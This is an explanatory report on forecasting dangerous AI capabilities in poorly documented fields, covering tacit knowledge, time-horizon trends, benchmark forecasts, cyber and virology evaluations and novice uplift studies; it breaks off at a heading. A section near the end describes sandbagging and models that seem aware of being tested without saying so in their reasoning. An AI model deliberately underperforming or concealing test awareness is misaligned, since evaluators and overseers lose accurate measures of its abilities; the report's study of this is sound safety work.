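# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities where public training data is scarce

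## What makes a field poorly covered by public training data?

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone produce a pathogen or disrupt a power station. AI developers use these estimates to decide which safeguards to build, and governments use them to decide what to regulate and when. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and the benchmarks with a long record mostly test programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but noted that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

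A field is poorly covered, or a closed domain, when public text lacks most of its working knowledge. Programmers post their code, errors and fixes online, so a model trained on the public internet has seen much of what a working programmer reads. Chemical plant engineers, laboratory biologists and weapons designers post far less. Their knowledge may be missing because its owners keep it private, because nobody wrote it down, or because a government classified it. A forecaster using programming scores to predict when a model could do something dangerous in one of these fields needs to know which reason applies, because a model would have to acquire the knowledge differently in each case.

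### Knowledge that its owners keep private

Industrial control is the clearest example. Programmable logic controllers are the small computers that run production lines, power grids and water treatment plants, and each manufacturer uses its own programming dialect. A timer written for a Siemens controller will not compile (turn into a program the machine can run) on a Mitsubishi Electric one, as Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf point out in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025). Manufacturers guard their control logic as trade secrets, and operators of critical sites often forbid AI tools that rely on outside cloud services. Much of the material is also in forms other than prose. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares (2026) lists schedules, wiring plans and functional diagrams in many formats, which make training laborious even for a company that owns the data.

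Scarce training data makes tests less reliable as well as models less capable. *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes training data as "notably lacking" in industrial control and warns about test questions that overlap with the open web pages in a model's training data. A model may score well on such questions only because they appeared in its training data.

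Still, private knowledge exists in files, and anyone who has the files can give them to a model. Kersting and colleagues, from a German research institute and Mitsubishi Electric, gave several models 100 programming requests in the company's dialect. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote programs that compiled 56% of the time unaided, and 87% of the time when a retrieval system supplied passages from the vendor's documentation. A much smaller model that fits on a laptop went from 23% to 73% after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The documents probably don't account for all of GPT-5's gain, because the retrieval set-up also included a long prompt spelling out the vendor's rules. Programs that compile can also be useless, and the small model often wrote incoherent logic that the compiler accepted.

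Models can do some tasks even without the files. Fares reports a test of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), on programs in RAPID, a proprietary language for ABB's robots. With only instructions and examples in the prompt, the model changed the arguments of a movement routine correctly more than 99% of the time. When it had to reverse a whole routine, accuracy fell to 84% with English prompts and 77% with German ones. The most likely reason it could do these tasks seems to be that RAPID is built much like languages in the model's training data.

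Private knowledge is a barrier only for people who lack access to it. A forecast that a model will be unable to program some controller may be correct when an outsider uses the model but wrong when the user is an employee who has the manuals.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. Its best-known demonstration is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was fairly small and cheap, and someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. There was a considerable literature on it by the time Collins wrote, and several people had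 tried to build one from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

Concealment explains some of this. Researchers wrote the early papers mainly to claim priority, and some admitted to holding details back. But the people with working lasers did not fully know what made them work. One group built what looked like an exact copy, could not get it to run and gave up. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. Yet a British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.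 Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without any contact, and his evidence concerns one instrument and a handful of teams.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) sorts the knowledge that scientists pass on in person into five kinds. The first is tricks that people conceal or that a journal has no room for. The second goes unsaid because the expert and the learner attend to different variables, so the expert does not think to mention it and the learner does not think to ask. The third has to be conveyed by pointing, showing or touching. The fourth is habits whose importance experts have never noticed, and the fifth is abilities they exercise without knowing how, like forming a grammatical sentence. Collins's case was a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories could not repeat for about 20 years. A Glasgow group succeeded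 in 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow team.

Models can acquire some of these kinds of tacit knowledge more easily than others. Concealed tricks are private knowledge, and one frank document would make them public. Unnoticed habits get written down once scientists understand them. Collins also describes how difficult experiments eventually turn into ready-made equipment, after which nobody needs the skill. Tacit barriers therefore tend to weaken over time, but programming scores don't measure how quickly.

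Practical work also leaves some records. *Notes2Skills* (2026) treats laboratory notebooks as a partial record of a scientist's judgement, for example in how the scientist qualifies a doubtful measurement. It does not claim to recover expertise that was never recorded. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses records of experts' decisions instead of notes. It finds that language models can learn from these records, put some of the underlying knowledge into words and help pass it on to novices. This method requires recorded decisions, which are common in office work but rarer in laboratory work.

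Evaluators have tried to test models on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Some were meant to be answerable only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and others only by having tried the procedure. Every model tested beat a strong PhD-level expert's score of 63%. But questions with written answers test knowledge that somebody has managed to write down, so they cover manual skill less well than tricks people keep secret and habits they have noticed.

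Opinions differ on how much the remainder matters. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) doubted that AI could match their intuition at the bench or in the field, though their complaints about noisy rooms and weak image recognition concern sensors more than tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counts tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but also cites an analysis arguing that people overstate these barriers.

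### Knowledge that governments classify

Classified material is usually written down, often in great detail, but the law keeps it out of public text. The TEA laser, for example, was secret for its first two years. Classified fields also involve plenty of unwritten skill. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, applies the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to the nuclear workforce.

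A model can obtain classified text only through an institution that holds it. In May 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that carry secret and more highly classified data. A model on such a network can read classified documents while it works, but this does not mean it is trained on them. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet allowed companies to train models on classified data, but was planning secure environments for it. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would use copies of the companies' models. By September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) was describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models, though that label would also fit models tuned on unclassified military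 material.

Someone outside may also work out a secret from public science. Governments worried about this long before AI. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory tested whether capable physicists could reach a secret result using only unclassified material. Classification keeps documents out of a model's training data, but not the underlying physics.

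### Where a model can gain ability

A model can acquire knowledge that public text lacks at several stages of its development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. These examples mostly lack whatever is missing from public text, though the model may still gain ability in one field from training on another, which is called transfer. Llama's performance in RAPID looks like an example of transfer.

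Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and needs much less data. The data could be hospitals' X-ray images or a manufacturer's old projects, and if the model is open-weight, the owner of the data can fine-tune it without the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned very capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. But those examples came from a stronger model that already had the skill, and in a closed domain there may be no such model to copy.

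Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and works best where software can check the answer. Closed domains differ in how easily answers can be checked. Control code can be checked with a compiler, and Kersting and colleagues used one to discard faulty training examples automatically. A laboratory experiment may take days to show whether a step was right.

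Finally, a user can supply material during the task. The model then draws on it without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. GPT-5 used Mitsubishi's documentation in this way. An agent, a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or laboratory equipment, can also gather material itself and observe the results of its actions. It might in principle discover facts that nobody has recorded.

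This makes it harder to say whether a model "has" an ability. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's best performance. The same model, GPT-5, scored 56% and 87% under different elicitation. In a closed domain, evaluators may lack documents that a well-placed user would have, and will then report a lower score than that user could get.

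### Scores, people and harm

A forecast may concern a test score, what people achieve with a model, or harm in the world. Test scores are the easiest to predict because there are long series of past scores, and for some years low scores helped rule out danger. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a model that fails an easy test is almost certainly far from a dangerous capability, while one that passes may or may not be close.

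Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A model can score well on tests and still provide little uplift. According to an essay from the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, while a trial with 153 novices found no significant effect of AI on completing a set of laboratory tasks. Part of the gap may be due to how people used the model, since 40% of users never uploaded an image to it. Uplift also depends on what a person already knows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore grades people by both explicit and tacit knowledge, and adopts an earlier division into novices, "sub-experts" with advanced theory but no practical experience of weapons work, and experts. The same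 model might do little for a novice who cannot handle the equipment but a good deal for a trained scientist who lacks one piece of theory.

Harm also requires more than a capable model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring the "distance to harm" for a particular actor, meaning what the actor already has, what the model adds, and what is still missing. An actor can lack materials, facilities and access to a target even when the model's knowledge is excellent. Karnofsky similarly argues that success on a test in a controlled setting does not establish that a model raises risk outside it. Extrapolating programming scores to a date for an attack on a plant involves at least two further predictions, usually made without data for either.

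### Why forecasts need lead time

Safeguards take time to build, so developers who wait for a realistic trial to show danger may act too late, even though waiting would spare them much of this guesswork. METR's essay estimates that recent filters against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse took teams of engineers months to develop. Karnofsky adds that protecting model weights against theft may need long planning and new staff, and that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably was an unsolved research problem in 2024. He therefore favours if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a named capability, and to delay release if they are not ready. Such a promise is only practical if work on the protections starts well before the capability arrives.

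Realistic trials are also slow. The novice trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Evaluators can rerun a programming benchmark on each new model within days, so they soon find errors in programming forecasts. Errors in forecasts about a laboratory science may take a year to correct, and those about a classified programme may never be corrected publicly.

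Governments then face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. How much harm a forecasting error does depends partly on whether the developer can reverse the release. A company that serves a model from its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the risk is higher than expected, and METR's essay suggests that a few months at somewhat higher risk may then be tolerable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its developer has to rely on the forecast made before release.

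## How are capability forecasts made, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters mostly extend a trend in the length of tasks that models can finish, predict a benchmark score from a measure of general ability, ask people for estimates, or reason from what a model would need in order to learn the skill. Each method requires different information about the field. Nearly all scored forecasts are about programming, mathematics and computer security, where data is plentiful.

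### Extending a time-horizon trend

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks.

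Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, then fits a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log T))

METR fits a and b separately for each model. A larger b means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length T at which a − b·log T equals zero, and the 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. Plotting the leading models' horizons against their release dates gives the trend. If the horizon is H today and keeps doubling every D months, it will be H × 2^(t/D) after t months. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time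 may have shortened to four months in 2024, and that the software-only task set is an important limitation.

To use this method in another field, a forecaster needs tasks with clear success criteria, skilled people willing to be timed on them, and results for several generations of models, but few closed domains have all three.

The method also uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty, which is only roughly right even for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Human time could be an even worse guide in a closed domain.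 An engineer who knows an undocumented quirk of a machine might take five minutes to fix a fault that a model without that knowledge might never fix.

### Predicting a score from general ability

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, go from a model's release date to a general index and from the index to a benchmark score. Their index is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. A model's rating rises when it wins. They fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models at each date, and then an S-shaped curve from rating to score, using all the models they have:

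rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near full marks.

The method was tested on 38 existing models and six benchmarks by fitting the curves to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from the date. Using an index built from other benchmark scores gave a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but those scores were not available for every leading model. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

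The method needs existing models' scores in the target field, and it works only if those scores keep rising with general ability as they did before. That is a reasonable assumption for programming, since every new model trains on a great deal of code. In a closed domain, however, a model might improve generally without picking up the missing knowledge. Also, if every existing model scores near zero, many S-curves fit the data about equally well but place the steep part at very different dates.

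### Asking forecasters

Organizers of a forecasting survey write questions, each with a date and a rule for settling the answer, then collect estimates and usually report the median. The respondents may be experts in the field or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They can consider factors that don't appear in any data series, such as a developer's decision to concentrate on a particular skill.

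Surveys are attractive for closed domains because people can answer questions about a field that has no benchmark. But respondents still need information to reason from, and the organiser needs an outcome that outsiders can observe. In a classified field, the people who know most may not be free to answer.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) reports Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cyberattack, spreading without human help and reasoning about themselves. The models showed no strong dangerous capabilities. Professional forecasters also estimated when later models would do well on the tests, and the median dates fell between 2025 and 2029.

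For cyberattack, the earlier forecast dates seem to have been more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for testing attack or defence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's most difficult range in every completed run. AISI had not planted a way in. This result is only a rough check on the 2024 forecasts, because the test was different and probably harder.

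### Reasoning from data and reward signals

Extrapolation helps little with tasks that models cannot yet do at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should start from the intrinsic difficulty of these tasks, based on how much computing each one takes, how much training data exists for it, and how hard it is to get a reward signal (feedback on whether the model's output was good).

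Erdil uses the human brain as proof that certain resources are enough for any mental task people can do. These are about 10^15 operations per second to run the system, 10^24 operations to train it, a good enough learning algorithm, and as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime. According to Erdil, developers already have all of these for most tasks except the algorithm. Finding it might take anywhere from about 10^30 operations, the most that developers could have used so far, to 10^45, the most that evolution could have used. Erdil treats each power of ten in between as equally likely. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives about a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher because developers can make up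 for a worse algorithm with more computing.

It is hard to put much weight on that number because it follows almost entirely from spreading the probability evenly over 15 powers of ten. The argument about which tasks come first is more useful here. Erdil expects AI to reach human level soonest on tasks where it has a large advantage in data and people's own algorithms are not especially efficient. Scientific reasoning should therefore come before perception and movement, which in a biology laboratory would mean planning and analysis before manual work.

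This is the only one of the four methods that directly accounts for missing data. Erdil's claim that developers can get a human lifetime's worth of data is least convincing for a closed domain, because often nobody has recorded what an apprentice sees, hears and feels. But the method does not readily produce dates, so it has no record of scored forecasts like the one for benchmarks.

Erdil's case rests largely on the failures of extrapolation. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, for example, omitted programming and mathematics, both of which were prominent by 2025. Such examples show that extrapolators miss new abilities, but not that reasoning from first principles would have correctly predicted when those abilities would appear. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level.

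### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026. The AI Digest, which runs public surveys on AI progress, had asked people to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored the survey, and its results also serve as a check on the January forecasts. Two of the starting scores below rose sharply when OpenAI announced o3, shortly after the survey opened.

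| Benchmark | Score when survey opened | Forecast from general index | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
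| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were about six or seven points too high, a substantial error given that the score could rise by only 28 points after o3. The survey median implied a rise of about 16 points from o3's score over the year, but the actual rise was about nine.

On Cybench, by contrast, both forecasts were at least 16 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave and found two likely mistakes. Some had judged the benchmark to be hard without extending its past trend, and many had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

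For RE-Bench, people's forecasts were far more accurate than the index's. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that this forecast might be too conservative, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models it was based on. A model passed the baseline by the end of 2025, although the result covers only five of the seven problems. The outcome was inside the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years is not much use for deciding when to build safeguards.

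Most of the survey's 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, the group's median forecast was too high on only one of the five benchmarks. Respondents were also fairly realistic about their uncertainty. The 80% ranges they gave contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% of the time for Cybench.

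They did worse on real-world outcomes than on benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk of models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A single event that happens after being given a 30% chance is weak evidence of bad judgement, but Epoch AI found that respondents had specifically not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help, an error that also appears in forecasts about biology. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. If so, closed domains should also be harder to forecast.

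### AISI's changing estimate for cyberattack

AISI has tracked time horizons for cyberattack, and its estimates changed quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculated the horizon at 80% success and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

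In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, at 4.7 months. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year (2^(12/8)), and at the second, about 5.9-fold (2^(12/4.7)). Over two years, the growth is 8-fold at the first rate and roughly 34-fold at the second. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

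Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether these models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had presented its curve as a description of past growth, not a prediction, but safeguards planned around the November figure would have been far out of date by the following spring.

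AISI acknowledges that its tests can measure little at this level. Without a token limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. With a limit, it can calculate one, but the result understates what models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and expects that performance would improve with more. Newer models gain the most from larger budgets, so a fixed limit probably also understates the speed of progress.

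The long end of the scale also depends on those six tasks, for which AISI has only a few human timings, and the longest is 12 hours. When a model solves nearly everything, AISI cannot tell from the results how much longer tasks would have to be before the model started to fail. The estimate for the period before Mythos Preview is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, compared with 4.7 months when all are included, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's software results.

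### Software progress in late 2026

METR's own estimate of the doubling time has also fallen. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

This allows a rough test of the original trend. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 32. The faster rate came much closer, although in early 2025 it rested on only about a year of data.

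More recent evidence did not always improve a forecast, however. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the test. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast than to the revision, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the figure is not a clean test of either forecast.

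The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if the human times were off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

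The trend may apply less well to tasks without checkable answers. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from the trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its real research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, if horizons on real work are growing just as fast. Naam finds that they are growing more slowly and that the gap is widening. The tasks differ in more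 than realism, so forecasters cannot simply apply the ratio elsewhere as a correction. Still, it suggests that AI performance on messy work lags behind performance on tidy tests even in software, the field with the most data.

### Weak elicitation and models that suspect a test

All of these forecasts depend on measurements of current models, which can be too low. One cause is weak elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up that Pimpale and colleagues used, but 62.2% with the best public set-up. They therefore forecast that models would reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation, and in January 2028, nearly two years later, with weak elicitation. The result at the end of 2025 was much closer to the strong-elicitation forecast for that date (87%) than to the weak-elicitation one (54%).

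If evaluators always measure half the true horizon, they still get the growth rate right, and their forecast is late by only one doubling time. The error is worse if they measure a shrinking share of the true horizon as models improve, because then they also underestimate the growth rate. This could easily happen in a closed domain, where testers may need to give a model better documents and more expert help as the tasks get harder.

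Models may also recognise that they are being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some can then deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, so this figure does not show that the model hid any ability. A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test, since *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos behaving as if it knew about a test without mentioning this in its reasoning.

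To a forecaster, a deliberately low score looks the same as a real lack of skill. In programming, users would probably soon notice a large gap between a model's scores and its ability, because so many people use models for daily work. Far fewer people use them to run a chemical plant or design a weapon, and those who do may have good reasons not to publish what they find.

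## What has AI achieved in laboratory tests and at the bench?

Laboratory biology has more published tests of AI than the other closed domains. Some are written questions about experiments that went wrong, and in others, novices work in a laboratory for days or weeks. Models now outscore specialists on many of the written questions, but in the largest bench trial so far, novices with AI finished the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

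### Written tests of practical know-how

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions meant to capture bench experience. They test what SecureBio, the nonprofit behind it, calls fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material.

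When the test came out in 2025, 36 virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio measured a score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5, higher than that of any specialist who had taken the test, although specialists often answered only part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.8% for that model in September.

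The gain of 12 points in about 17 months understates the models' progress because the marking is strict. Suppose a question has six statements, and a model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of getting credit is then q^6. On this rough assumption, o3 judged about 87% of statements correctly and GPT-6 Astra about 91%, compared with 78% for the specialists. The models' error rate per statement therefore fell from about 13% to 9%.

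Models are also improving on rarer knowledge. World Class Biology, also from SecureBio, is a set of 96 free-response questions about things that only a handful of leading experts know. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 68.3%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. When SecureBio's biologists gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. This suggests that models can sometimes work out things missing from their training data, though it is a single case and the judges already knew the answer.

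### Published and unpublished protocols

If missing text were the main obstacle, models should do better on published laboratory protocols than on unpublished ones. OpenAI tests its models on both. For published protocols, it uses 108 questions adapted from ProtocolQA, a public dataset. Each question contains a well-known protocol with a serious error added and a description of the bad result, and the model must say how to fix it. For unpublished protocols, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down protocols they had used themselves, and to substantially change several steps of any that came from a publication. The resulting test, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about subtle, realistic mistakes in 52 protocols.

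The table shows how two OpenAI models scored on these tests and on the Virology Capabilities Test. The expert mark is roughly the score that one expert in five exceeded. The last column counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability.

| Test | Expert mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (published protocols) | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
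| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |

GPT-6 Astra scored below the expert mark on published protocols and above it on unpublished ones, the opposite of what one would expect if missing text were the main problem. Most of the reversal comes from the experts, whose mark was about 18 points lower on the unpublished protocols, while Astra's score was only seven points higher. Biologists may know a published protocol from their own work but have probably never seen another laboratory's private version, so they also lose the advantage of familiarity. The two tests also used different experts and different kinds of mistakes. The results don't show how much better Astra would do if it had trained on the private protocols, but they suggest that general knowledge is often enough to find a mistake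 in a private protocol.

Refusals make some of these scores hard to interpret. On the 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions that OpenAI also used for its gpt-oss models, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, so Astra could be well below that level or well above it. OpenAI is considering retiring both this test and TroubleshootingBench because scores may have stopped rising with ability. Models get only about half the questions right, which is an odd point for scores to level off. Perhaps many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or leave out necessary details.

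Unpublished experimental results seem harder for AI models to work out than unpublished know-how. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model gets measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and has to predict how the rest behave. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 would be perfect, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had set 0.60 as the threshold for a worrying level of skill, and Astra also scored below the thresholds on three other prediction tests. However, OpenAI based these thresholds largely on expert opinion and did not give the tests to people, so Astra may be better than a biologist at these predictions.

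### Novices at a computer

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, partly because of these test scores, but says laboratory studies may change that conclusion. The tests measure how well the model answers carefully written questions, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and recognise a bad answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a model's skill novices can use at a computer. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either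 with or without AI. Participants worked on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, and compare the answers.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study reports that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while specialists scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also outscored specialists on two of the three other tests that had specialist scores.

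Even so, models working alone usually did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Many novices checked the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much, since 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them.

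In one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Novices without AI scored 58.2%, and those with AI scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left participants with a reading task instead of a search. If so, much of AI's value to novices may come from finding the right document, and someone who already has it would gain less. But this task also had the most problems. The researchers accidentally left out a required part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer.

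### The Active Site trial

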